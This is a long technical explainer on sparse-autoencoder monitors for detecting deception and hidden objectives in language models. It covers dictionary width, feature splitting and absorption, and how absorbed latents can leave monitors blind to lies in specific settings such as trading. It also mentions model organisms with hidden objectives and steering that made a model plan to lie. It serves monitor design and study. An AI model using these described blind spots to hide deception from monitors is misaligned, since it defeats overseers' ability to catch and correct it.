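# Choosing the granularity of sparse-autoencoder monitors for deception and hidden objectives

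## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary width and deception monitors

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce each one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few components, called latents, chosen from a large set. Some latents fire mostly on text about one recognisable subject, and in large models these subjects include secrecy, manipulation and betrayal. This suggests that developers could catch a model deceiving its users by running an SAE alongside it and raising a flag when a latent related to deception fires.

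The choice of which latents a deception monitor should watch depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary, which has no natural value and is set by the designers. The same activations can yield one general latent for a subject in a small SAE and a dozen specialised ones in a large SAE. A monitor that watches only one of the dozen may miss most of the cases it was built to catch, while one that watches the general latent may raise too many false alarms.

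### How an SAE decomposes activations

Most SAEs for large models read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. At any token this is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a network can represent more than $n$ properties by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of this overlap, known as superposition. An SAE is meant to undo superposition by giving each property its own direction in a larger space.

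Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public release of several hundred SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, divide the network into an encoder and a decoder. Written out for each latent $i$, the two halves are

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

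The encoder on the left takes the dot product of the activation with each latent's encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ and adds a learned constant $b_i$. This turns the activation into a list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of $M$ non-negative numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Each number is the strength of one latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to exactly zero; in the Gemma SAEs it does so whenever a latent's value falls below a threshold learned for that latent. The decoder on the right multiplies each remaining strength by that latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds the results to a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ to approximate the original activation. Training minimises

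$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ counts the latents that fire and $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the loss. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic study that brought SAEs to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, penalised the summed strengths of the latents instead of their number. This penalty is known to make active latents too weak.

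Neither loss measures whether latents are meaningful to humans. Training favours any dictionary that reconstructs activations accurately with few active latents, so whether a given latent matches a human concept has to be investigated afterwards. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the unit of the SAE and "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. Older papers use "feature" for both, and terms such as "feature splitting" still follow that usage.

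SAE latents also capture only part of the activations. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, which had a million or more latents, fewer than 300 fired on an average token, and together these explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. A monitor that uses only latents misses the rest. A weaker sparsity penalty lets more latents fire, but *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes the larger active sets as noisier.

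### Dictionary width and feature splitting

The number $M$ is the dictionary width. The Gemma 2 release includes SAEs with about 16,400 to about a million latents. Some form a series in which the width doubles at each step, so researchers can compare widths on the same activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) added public SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had widths of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million.

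A wider SAE rebuilds activations more accurately at the same sparsity and has room for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary tends to have to be before the concept gets its own latent. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion working latents. Even with a dictionary of 34 million latents, they could find latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Part of the problem is that about 65 percent of the latents in the widest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. An unusual form of deceit may therefore have no latent of its own at any width that researchers can practically train.

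However, some of a wider SAE's extra capacity goes to dividing concepts that a narrower SAE already represents. In this process, called feature splitting, several more specific latents replace one broad latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the narrowest of three SAEs corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the widest. Sometimes a broad latent still appears to represent the general concept but no longer fires on cases covered by a more specific latent, a fault called feature absorption. The punctuation and San Francisco examples concern concrete subjects, and neither establishes that a latent for lying splits in the same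 way.

Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,400 to 524,000 latents, all with roughly 50 active per token, and found that most latents fired less often as width grew. With exactly 50 active per token, the average latent would fire on about one token in 330 in the narrowest dictionaries and one in 10,500 in the widest. Some latents fire very often at every width, so individual latents can differ a lot from these averages.

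Results about whole sets of latents can be much more stable than this. When *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* repeated its comparison of the influence of script, wording, language and meaning with 262,000 latents instead of 16,000, the ordering barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring for analyses that pool many latents, but it provides little evidence about a monitor that depends on one.

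### Where the labels come from

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so researchers have language models label them. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the labelling model receives ten documents on which a latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten on which it does not, and infers what makes the latent fire. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a test in which a second model is given only the description and a new excerpt and must predict whether the latent fires. The harder version uses excerpts where a similar latent fires but the one being tested does not.

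A label made this way summarises the texts on which a latent fired. Even if it describes those texts accurately, it can mislead a monitor's designer, who needs to know about the texts on which the latent should have fired but didn't. Templeton and colleagues checked several latents for specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active. They had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activations of each latent, and strong activations matched the labels well. They found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active when the concept is present, because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about an abstract concept. They left this largely to future work.

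*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) studied that problem by generating new passages to fit a latent's label and checking whether the latent fired on them. Eight latents had a label score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. Three of these failures may come from the test, since the generated passages opened with the triggering text. The other five show that a latent with a high-scoring label can still fail to fire on text that fits the label.

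A 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, recounted by Shi and colleagues, also gives reason for caution. Annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in BERT, an earlier language model. They found one for 80 percent of the model's own coordinates and 82 percent of random directions, but only 14 percent of random sets of sentences. People readily find themes in top examples, especially themes as broad as "deception".

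### Measuring a monitor

A monitor scores a model's activations during use and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Its recall is the share of true cases that it flags, and the true cases it misses are false negatives. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. As an invented example, suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 100 of which are lies. One monitor watches a single broad latent, and another watches a single specialised latent.

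| Latent watched | Lies flagged | Lies missed | Honest answers flagged | Honest answers passed | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 80 | 20 | 99 | 9,801 | 80% | 1% |
| Specialised | 30 | 70 | 10 | 9,890 | 30% | 0.1% |

Someone who inspects only the flagged answers will prefer the specialised latent, because three quarters of its flags are correct, against fewer than half of the broad latent's. Lies are rare, so even a 1 percent error rate on honest answers gives the broad latent more false flags than true ones. Inspecting only flagged answers leaves out the 70 missed lies. Automatic labelling leaves them out too, because it also starts from the cases where the latent fired.

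Lowering the monitor's threshold may not help. The encoder sets weak latents to exactly zero, so a lie on which the latent does not fire gets the same score as most honest answers, and any threshold low enough to catch it flags everything. The AUROC, a common summary of performance across all thresholds, is the probability that the detector scores a random true case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. If the two monitors above report only whether their latent fired, their AUROCs are about 0.90 and 0.65.

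False alarms also accumulate over the length of an answer. A latent may fire wrongly on only one harmless token in 10,000, but a monitor that flags an answer whenever the latent fires anywhere in it would flag nearly one in ten harmless answers of 1,000 tokens, if the errors are independent. A designer who watches more latents to regain lost recall also takes on the false alarms from each one.

### What counts as deception

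Recall has no meaning until someone says what the true cases are, and the phrase "deception latent" covers at least three different targets.

Latents for text about deception are the easiest to find. Templeton and colleagues list latents for secrecy, influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time. The passages that activate them most describe things people and companies do, such as donating under a pseudonym, changing a firm's terms once a takeover is complete, or waiting ten years for revenge. The training text for these SAEs contained no conversations in the format that the model's users see. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Some of the latents do influence behaviour. Raising the secrecy latent to five times its maximum made the model plan to lie to the user, but this does not show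 that the latent activates when the model lies unprompted. A monitor that detects the topic of deception would also flag fiction about it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier kind of detector, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations under instructions to be honest or dishonest, which often flagged fiction and role-play.

A monitor for lying has a narrower target, false statements that the model itself makes. Models often say false things by mistake, so *Telling FIBS* (2026) restricts its detectors to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Such a statement need not activate any latent with a label about lying. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which its architecture makes impossible. They singled out a latent with the label "internal conflicts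 and dilemmas" that was active just before the reply. When they raised its activation to twice its maximum, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not forget. This example is a single prompt, and the researchers did not measure how often the latent fires on other untruths or on honest answers about hard choices. Still, it suggests that searching the labels for "lie" is a poor way to choose which latents to monitor.

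A model may learn in training to pursue a lasting hidden objective that its developers did not intend, such as pleasing a faulty scoring system. It may pursue that objective across thousands of conversations without making a false statement in most of them. A monitor then has to detect a property of the model that may leave only a faint trace in any one answer. Researchers study hidden objectives with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites AuditBench, a collection of 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours.

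### Monitoring and auditing

An alignment audit investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, and it uses latents differently from a monitor. Investigators have time to run further experiments and discard false leads. They may need only one latent that fires on a few revealing passages, provided they can interpret it. A specialised latent can be more useful to them than a broad one. For example, a latent for "biding time and hiding strength" is more informative than one for "secrecy". Such a latent can miss most instances of the behaviour and still be useful, because the investigators will confirm the finding by other means.

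A monitor has no such second stage unless someone builds one. It must respond to each case as it comes, including in contexts its designers did not anticipate, so it needs either a latent that stays broad or a group of specialised latents that together cover these cases. The harm comes from relying on one specialised detector as if it covered every case, not from specialisation itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which probes matched to a type of deception outperformed general ones.

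The way researchers search for latents can hide this problem. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were too large to inspect exhaustively, so Templeton and colleagues often wrote a set of prompts on one theme and kept the latents that fired on all of them but not on contrasting prompts. This filter would tend to keep broad latents if the prompts contained varied lies, and to discard specialised ones that fired on only some of the prompts. If the lies were all of one kind, a specialised latent would pass the filter and look general. Either outcome is acceptable for an auditor, but someone who designed a monitor using such a uniform set would discover the mistake only when they saw other kinds of lies.

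The two uses also differ in how much they need an SAE. A monitor's target is fixed in advance, so its designers can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads the activations directly. Shi and colleagues conclude that such supervised directions are strong baselines for concepts named in advance, and that dictionaries are particularly attractive for finding concepts nobody had named. Lie detection seems to fit this pattern. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors that used SAE latents instead of Gemma-2-27B's raw activations scored about the same or slightly worse on average, with some gains on lies that involved pressure to cause harm. The readable latents of a wide dictionary are more useful in an audit for an unknown objective, because there are no labelled examples to train a probe on.

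## Why a broad deception latent may stop firing in a wider dictionary

In a wider dictionary, an SAE's training loss can favour a set of narrow latents over a single broad deception latent. Training can also keep the broad latent but stop it from firing on some lies. How a monitor's designer should respond depends on what the narrow latents correspond to in the model, a question to which researchers have proposed two answers.

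### Two readings of feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. The smallest SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three, which fired mainly on letters, on digits and on encoded plain text, and the largest had many more. They conjectured that the model has a very large set of "true features", and that similar ones cluster in nearly the same direction because they have similar effects on the output. A small SAE has too few latents to separate the features in a cluster, so it covers them all with one latent.

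If this fine-grained reading is right, a model might have separate features for flattery, forged documents and concealed trades, and no general feature for deception. The broad latent in a narrow SAE would then only approximate these features, and a wider SAE would describe the model more accurately without it.

According to the composite reading, the narrow latents are combinations of simpler features that the model represents separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. The nine carry no more information than the six, but the sparsity penalty favours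 them because fewer are active at once.

Deception could combine with its settings in the same way. Suppose a model has one feature for deception and one for exams, and text about exams often involves cheating. A wide SAE can then use fewer active latents if it has one for "deception in exams" that fires in place of the two general ones. The general "deception" latent would then miss every case of cheating in an exam, even though the model represents those cases with the same feature as any other deception.

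Both readings predict that split latents point in similar directions, so observing this similarity does not favour either one. For a more direct test, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler components. The components of a latent for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, space and words with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. The components also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. *MetaSAEs* (2026) turns this test into a training method that penalises an SAE for directions that a meta-SAE can easily rebuild.

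These results show that many narrow latents are at least partly composite. However, the components explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, and a meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse, so its components may not be the model's basic units. A wider SAE also adds information that a narrower one lacks. In a comparison of two small SAEs, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller. The two readings may well hold for different concepts, and none of these experiments concerned deception.

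The design of a monitor depends on whether the model has a general deception signal. Under the composite reading, every lie contains the same direction, so a detector could read it from the activations even when the broad latent is off. There may be no such direction under the fine-grained reading, and the designer would then have to build a detector from many specific directions.

### How absorption lowers the training loss

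A two-feature example shows how a sparsity penalty can put gaps in a broad latent. Let $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $\mathbf{w}_1$ is the direction for deception and $\mathbf{w}_2$ is the direction for a trading context, such as an AI agent managing a portfolio. For simplicity, assume for now that the trading context appears only alongside deception, although this is false of real text. If we ignore everything else in the activation, a deceptive token produces $\mathbf{w}_1$ outside a trading context and $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$ within one.

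A faithful code has one latent for each direction. On $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$ both fire with strength 1, so the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the strengths, has a value of 2 before multiplication by $\lambda$. An absorbing code keeps $\mathbf{w}_1$ as the decoder direction of the broad latent but gives the other latent the normalised sum of the two directions:

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{u}.$$

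The combined latent can now rebuild the activation alone, with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. The encoder must switch the broad latent off at the same time, and these two rows achieve that:

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{broad}} = \mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2, \qquad \mathbf{e}_{\text{combined}} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{w}_2.$$

Each latent's strength is the dot product of its row with the activation, or zero if that product is negative.

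| Activation | Faithful code: deception latent | Faithful code: trading latent | Absorbing code: broad latent | Absorbing code: combined latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{w}_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.414 |

Both codes rebuild both activations perfectly, and the absorbing code has the lower penalty, so the loss favours it.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named the phenomenon, proves a version of this result that includes intermediate stages. In the proof, the combined latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the deception direction, from 0 in the faithful code to 1 in the absorbing one. When both features are present, the penalty is $2 - \delta$, which falls to 1 instead of 1.414 because the proof lets the decoder vectors have any length. SAE designers who use an L1 penalty can fix that length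 at one so that training can't lower the penalty by lengthening the decoder vectors and shrinking the latents' activations. With the length fixed, the penalty becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.414. Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, so training can move gradually from one code to the other.

Chanin and colleagues also observed this in small SAEs trained on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one feature, present in 5 percent of the data, occur only alongside another, present in 25 percent. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. They saw the same pattern in a slightly larger experiment that replaced the L1 penalty with a fixed budget of active latents. Under a budget, each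 latent that absorption saves can be used to reduce reconstruction error elsewhere.

More training may not close the gap. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts produce absorption at partial minima of the loss. These are points where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not lower the loss, so training can settle there.

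In the two-feature example, the broad latent misses cases only because of its encoder. Its decoder direction is still $\mathbf{w}_1$, so adding that direction to the model's activations should push the model towards deception as strongly as before. Steering experiments, such as the one that made Claude 3 Sonnet plan to lie by raising its secrecy latent, therefore cannot show that a latent fires on every case of its concept.

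### The effect on recall

Suppose that 6 percent of all tokens involve deception without the trading context, 4 percent involve deception with it, and the SAE has learned the absorbing code. The broad latent then fires on six of every ten deceptive tokens, and its measured performance depends on which deceptive tokens are in the test set.

| Deceptive tokens in the test set | Recall of the broad latent | AUROC |
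|---|---|---|
| Outside trading only | 100% | 1.00 |
| Both, in the proportions above | 60% | 0.80 |
| Within trading only | 0% | 0.50 |

In this example, recall equals the share of test lies that come from outside trading. A developer who tested the monitor only on lies from everyday conversations would measure perfect recall, but the monitor would catch no lies if it were then installed on a trading agent.

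The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The broad latent never fires on an honest token, so it would score highly on a label-scoring test. The reconstruction error is zero under both codes, and the average number of active latents per token falls from 0.14 to 0.10, which looks like an improvement. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features among several latents.

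### Clean splitting and absorption

A latent can split without leaving gaps. The three base64 latents in the Anthropic study together seemed to cover everything the single latent had covered. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that begin with an uppercase "L" and another for those that begin with a lowercase "l". Neither alone is enough to detect the letter, but their labels make the relationship obvious, so a designer can monitor both.

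Another SAE for the same model had a latent that appeared to fire on words beginning with "S". It fired on most of them but stayed off for "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The researchers found that switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. This effect disappeared once they removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed towards "starts with S". The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the first-letter information, while the general latent still looked as if it detected every word beginning with "S".

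The latents involved can have identical firing patterns in the two cases. In the trading example, the broad latent and the combined latent together fire on all deception, just as a cleanly split pair would. But it is hard to know that the combined latent belongs to the family, because its label may well describe the specific content, such as trading. Someone compiling a list of deception latents would then have no reason to include it.

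A search by direction can also miss the absorbing latent. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the first letter, about a fifth of the main latent's, but compensated by firing about five times as strongly. The derivation above suggests that such cases might be common, because absorption saves the most when the absorbing latent is hardest to recognise. If the trading component is three times as strong as the deception component, the saving from absorption rises from 0.59 to 0.84, while the combined latent's similarity to the deception direction falls from 0.71 to 0.32.

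*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. In its framework, a group of latents detects a concept if all of them fire on essentially every input in the set, so adding a latent to the group can only reduce the number of inputs it covers. A monitor for a concept split across several latents should instead raise a flag when any of them fires. The split is clean if every input in the set activates at least one latent that a designer can recognise as relevant. Under absorption, some inputs activate none of these latents.

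Clean splitting may also remove the broad latent altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model a family of concepts whose members share one direction, with each member adding a component of size $\alpha$ of its own. Suppose $k$ members are present at once and each active latent costs $\lambda$. One latent per member rebuilds the activation exactly and costs $\lambda k$. A single broad latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The broad latent is therefore the cheaper option only if

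$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

This threshold matched the researchers' direct cost comparisons on artificial data to within 15 percent in all 30 settings that they tried. (They use "absorption" for the case where the broad latent replaces the specific ones, which is the reverse of the usage here.)

When $k = 1$, no value of $\lambda$ gives the broad latent a lower loss than the specific ones. So if a passage usually contains one kind of lie at a time, and the SAE has a latent for every kind, the loss favours the specific latents. In this model, a narrow dictionary keeps a broad deception latent only because it has too few latents to give each kind of lie its own.

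### Whether deception meets the assumptions

The derivation of absorption assumed a strict hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Spelling fits this assumption because "short" always begins with "s", but trading does not, since most trades are honest. On an honest trade, the encoder rows given above would activate the combined latent, and the reconstruction would be $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$, which includes deception absent from the original activation. If honest trades are common, this error gives the code a higher training loss than the faithful one.

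A wider dictionary can avoid that error with a third latent. The encoder rows $\mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2$ and $\mathbf{w}_2 - \mathbf{w}_1$ detect deception alone and trading alone. The third latent, with encoder row $\sqrt{2}(\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2)$ and bias $-\sqrt{2}$, fires only when both are present. Exactly one latent is then active in each case, and the reconstruction is perfect without any hierarchy. The latent for deception alone still doesn't fire when trading is also present. The "deception in exams" latent could arise in the same way, since this requires only a spare latent, which extra width provides.

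Training would still have to favour this use of the spare latent over others. Suppose the L1 penalty is the same, with $\lambda = 0.1$, directions have length one, and the combination occurs on 4 percent of tokens. The combined latent then lowers the loss more than a latent for a new concept that appears on fewer than about one token in 400. More generally, the combined latent lowers the loss more whenever the new concept is more than about 15 times rarer than the combination. An SAE can therefore use latents for combinations of common concepts while some rare concepts have none.

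This comparison also suggests that deception might escape this effect because it is rare. The example has it in 10 percent of all tokens, far more than is plausible in ordinary text. The saving from a combined latent is proportional to how often its parts occur together, so an SAE would tend to combine more common concepts first. Combinations that involve deception might appear only at large widths, and those for well-documented settings such as exams or fraud should appear before those for an AI agent concealing its own trades. A latent for deception as a topic is probably more likely to develop such gaps than one that tracks the model's own lies, though no experiment described here tests that.

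Some kinds of deception form a strict hierarchy, since a forged signature, a phishing email or a cover story always involves deceit. If the model represents each as a general deception direction plus something specific, the original two-latent derivation applies, and absorption can occur without a third latent or a high frequency.

When the assumptions hold only roughly, absorption can be partial. Chanin and colleagues repeated their artificial experiment with a specific feature that occurred alongside the general one 95 percent of the time and alone otherwise. The general latent then fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1.00 when the general feature was alone. They also tried a strict hierarchy in which the strength of the general feature varied. With both features at full strength, the general latent fired at only 0.22, and when the general feature fell to 0.75, the latent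 did not fire at all. Lowering a monitor's threshold would recover the weak activations but not the missing ones. The 95 percent co-occurrence rate is also far higher than in trading, where most activity is not deceptive.

The remaining assumption is that the model has a single deception direction that adds to the direction for the context. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where unreliable latents would matter, but they tested only artificial features and the first letters of words. Researchers could adapt their method to deception by collecting lies on which a broad latent stays off and checking whether another active latent supplies the deception direction. If one does, that latent has absorbed the deception direction. If none does, the model may represent those lies differently, or the signal may be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct,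 in which case adding more latents to the monitor would not help.

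## What controlled studies of splitting show as width grows

Every word has a known first letter, so researchers can count exactly how many cases a latent for a given first letter misses. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues used first-letter spelling to measure splitting and absorption in Gemma 2 2B, with public SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

### The first-letter experiment

The researchers gave the model prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of a new, single-token word. They recorded the activation at that token, trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 percent of the words, and tested the probes on the rest. The probes served as the reference. If a probe can predict the letter from an activation, the activation encodes the letter linearly, and a latent for that letter that does not activate has failed to detect it.

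For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. One latent usually stood out clearly, or at most a few did. They scored it by its F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

No SAE matched the probes. The "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short" had an F1 of 0.81.

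Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. Average F1 was highest at about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best setting varied by letter. For rare letters such as "Z", the sparsest SAE was best. A single sparsity setting is therefore unlikely to suit every concept that a monitor has to cover. Shi and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which found that SAEs with too few active latents mix correlated features, and that many widely used SAEs have too few. This mixing may explain some of the poor results for very sparse SAEs.

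### Separating splits from gaps

A letter may have several latents, as "L" does for its uppercase and lowercase forms, so a fair test of recall must include all of them. To find them, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on all of an SAE's latents, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. They ranked the latents by weight and trained a new classifier on only the top $k$, for each $k$ from 1 to 15. Whenever one more latent raised F1 by over 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For "L" in one SAE, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For "N", no extra latent added as much as 0.01. They judged that any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.05 would work well.

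This test leaves out absorbing latents because each one covers so few words. In an invented example, a general latent fires on 700 of the 1,000 words that begin with "S" and on no other words, for an F1 of 0.824. A latent that adds three forms of "short" raises this to 0.826, but a latent would have to add about 45 words to pass the test. A designer who built a latent family by adding the most useful latent each time would stop long before covering the 300 missing words, even if a hundred absorbing latents together covered them all.

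The researchers therefore measured absorption separately, in four steps:

1. They collected the test words that the probe classified correctly but on which every latent in the split was silent. If a letter had more than 200 misses, they sampled 200.
2. For each word, they estimated how far the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters, would fall if they switched off each active latent.
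3. They counted the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent.
4. They divided the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

The "short" case passes easily. Switching off the absorbing latent lowered the score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5.

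### Absorption by width and sparsity

The absorption rate rose with both width and sparsity. It varied widely between letters and had no clear trend across layers. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 0.35. This figure is approximate because Chanin and colleagues show the rates only in graphs.

At a rate of 0.35, even a monitor that used every latent from the split would miss at least 35 percent of the words that the probe gets right. Collecting the latents that obviously belong to a concept is therefore not enough to close the gaps.

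The true rate could be higher or lower. Chanin and colleagues consider their measure an underestimate because it leaves out words on which several latents share the absorption or the main latent still fires weakly. Shi and colleagues point out that the measure depends on three hand-set thresholds and that nobody has estimated how often it mistakenly counts a word as absorbed. The measure also stops working at around layer 18 of the model's 26, by which point the model has moved the letter information to the position of the answer.

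The effect of width is less certain than the existence of absorption. The experiment compared only two widths, one four times the other, and Lieberum and colleagues had trained the wider SAEs on twice as much data (8 billion tokens rather than 4 billion). Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs that they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

In a further experiment, they tried to change the first letter the model reported by switching off the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual strength. This worked better with the narrower SAEs. Even in the best cases, it worked completely for some words and not at all for others, as one would expect if other latents still carried the first letter of some words.

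### Other concepts with known labels

A wider dictionary can also improve the detection of a known concept. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on models that play board games, where the board position supplies exact labels. SAEs with 8,192 latents matched the known board properties better than those with 4,096, although the usual label-free measures did not distinguish the two widths. This is possibly because the smaller SAEs had no latents for some of these properties. If so, extra width can help a monitor when its concept has no latent yet, but can hurt when the concept already has a broad latent.

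Narrow dictionaries also have their own problem, feature hedging. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by merging correlated features into one latent. A broad "deception" latent from a narrow SAE might therefore also fire on topics that often accompany deception, such as crime. Choosing a narrower SAE to avoid gaps could therefore cause more false alarms.

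Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues also describe, studied a different kind of labelled concept in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences about two people, and the model had to predict which name came next. One yes-or-no property of these sentences, about the position of the names, was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets barely overlapped. Someone reading these latents' labels would be unlikely to group them together.

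The same researchers showed that an SAE can split a concept even when the data has no finer structure. They generated points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the data had exactly two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two at every sparsity penalty up to a high value. Here the specialised latents correspond neither to finer features nor to combinations of simpler ones. Some narrow latents in a wide dictionary may likewise give an auditor no information about how the model represents deception.

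### Firing rates on the Gemma ladder

The SAEs in the first-letter experiment came from Gemma Scope. In its series of SAEs with $2^{14}$ to $2^{19}$ latents, most latents fired less often as width grew. Lieberum and colleagues measured this over 20,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, using SAEs trained with the same sparsity penalty at every width.

The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared span an even larger ratio of dictionary sizes, from 768 latents to 98,304. About 35 latents were active per token in the smallest SAE and about 44 in the largest. The average latent therefore fired on one token in 22 in the smallest SAE and one in 2,200 in the largest.

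Firing rates matter to a monitor because they limit recall. A latent can't correctly flag more tokens than it fires on, so

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{\text{share of tokens on which the latent fires}}{\text{share of tokens on which the concept is present}}.$$

Suppose a concept is present on one token in 1,000. The average latent in the widest Gemma SAE fires on about one token in 10,500, so a latent with that rate could cover at most a tenth of the concept's tokens. The average latent in the narrowest SAE fires on one token in 330, which is often enough that its firing rate doesn't limit recall. A designer needs only a rough estimate of how common the concept is to make this check. However, the limit applies to recall measured per token, and a monitor may need only one correct activation to flag a whole answer.

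The Gemma series doesn't establish that broad latents disappear, because wider SAEs also add latents for rare concepts, which lowers the average firing rate even if every old latent stays the same. Lieberum and colleagues did not test any labelled concept, so their measurements can't separate this effect from splitting.

### Stitching dictionaries together

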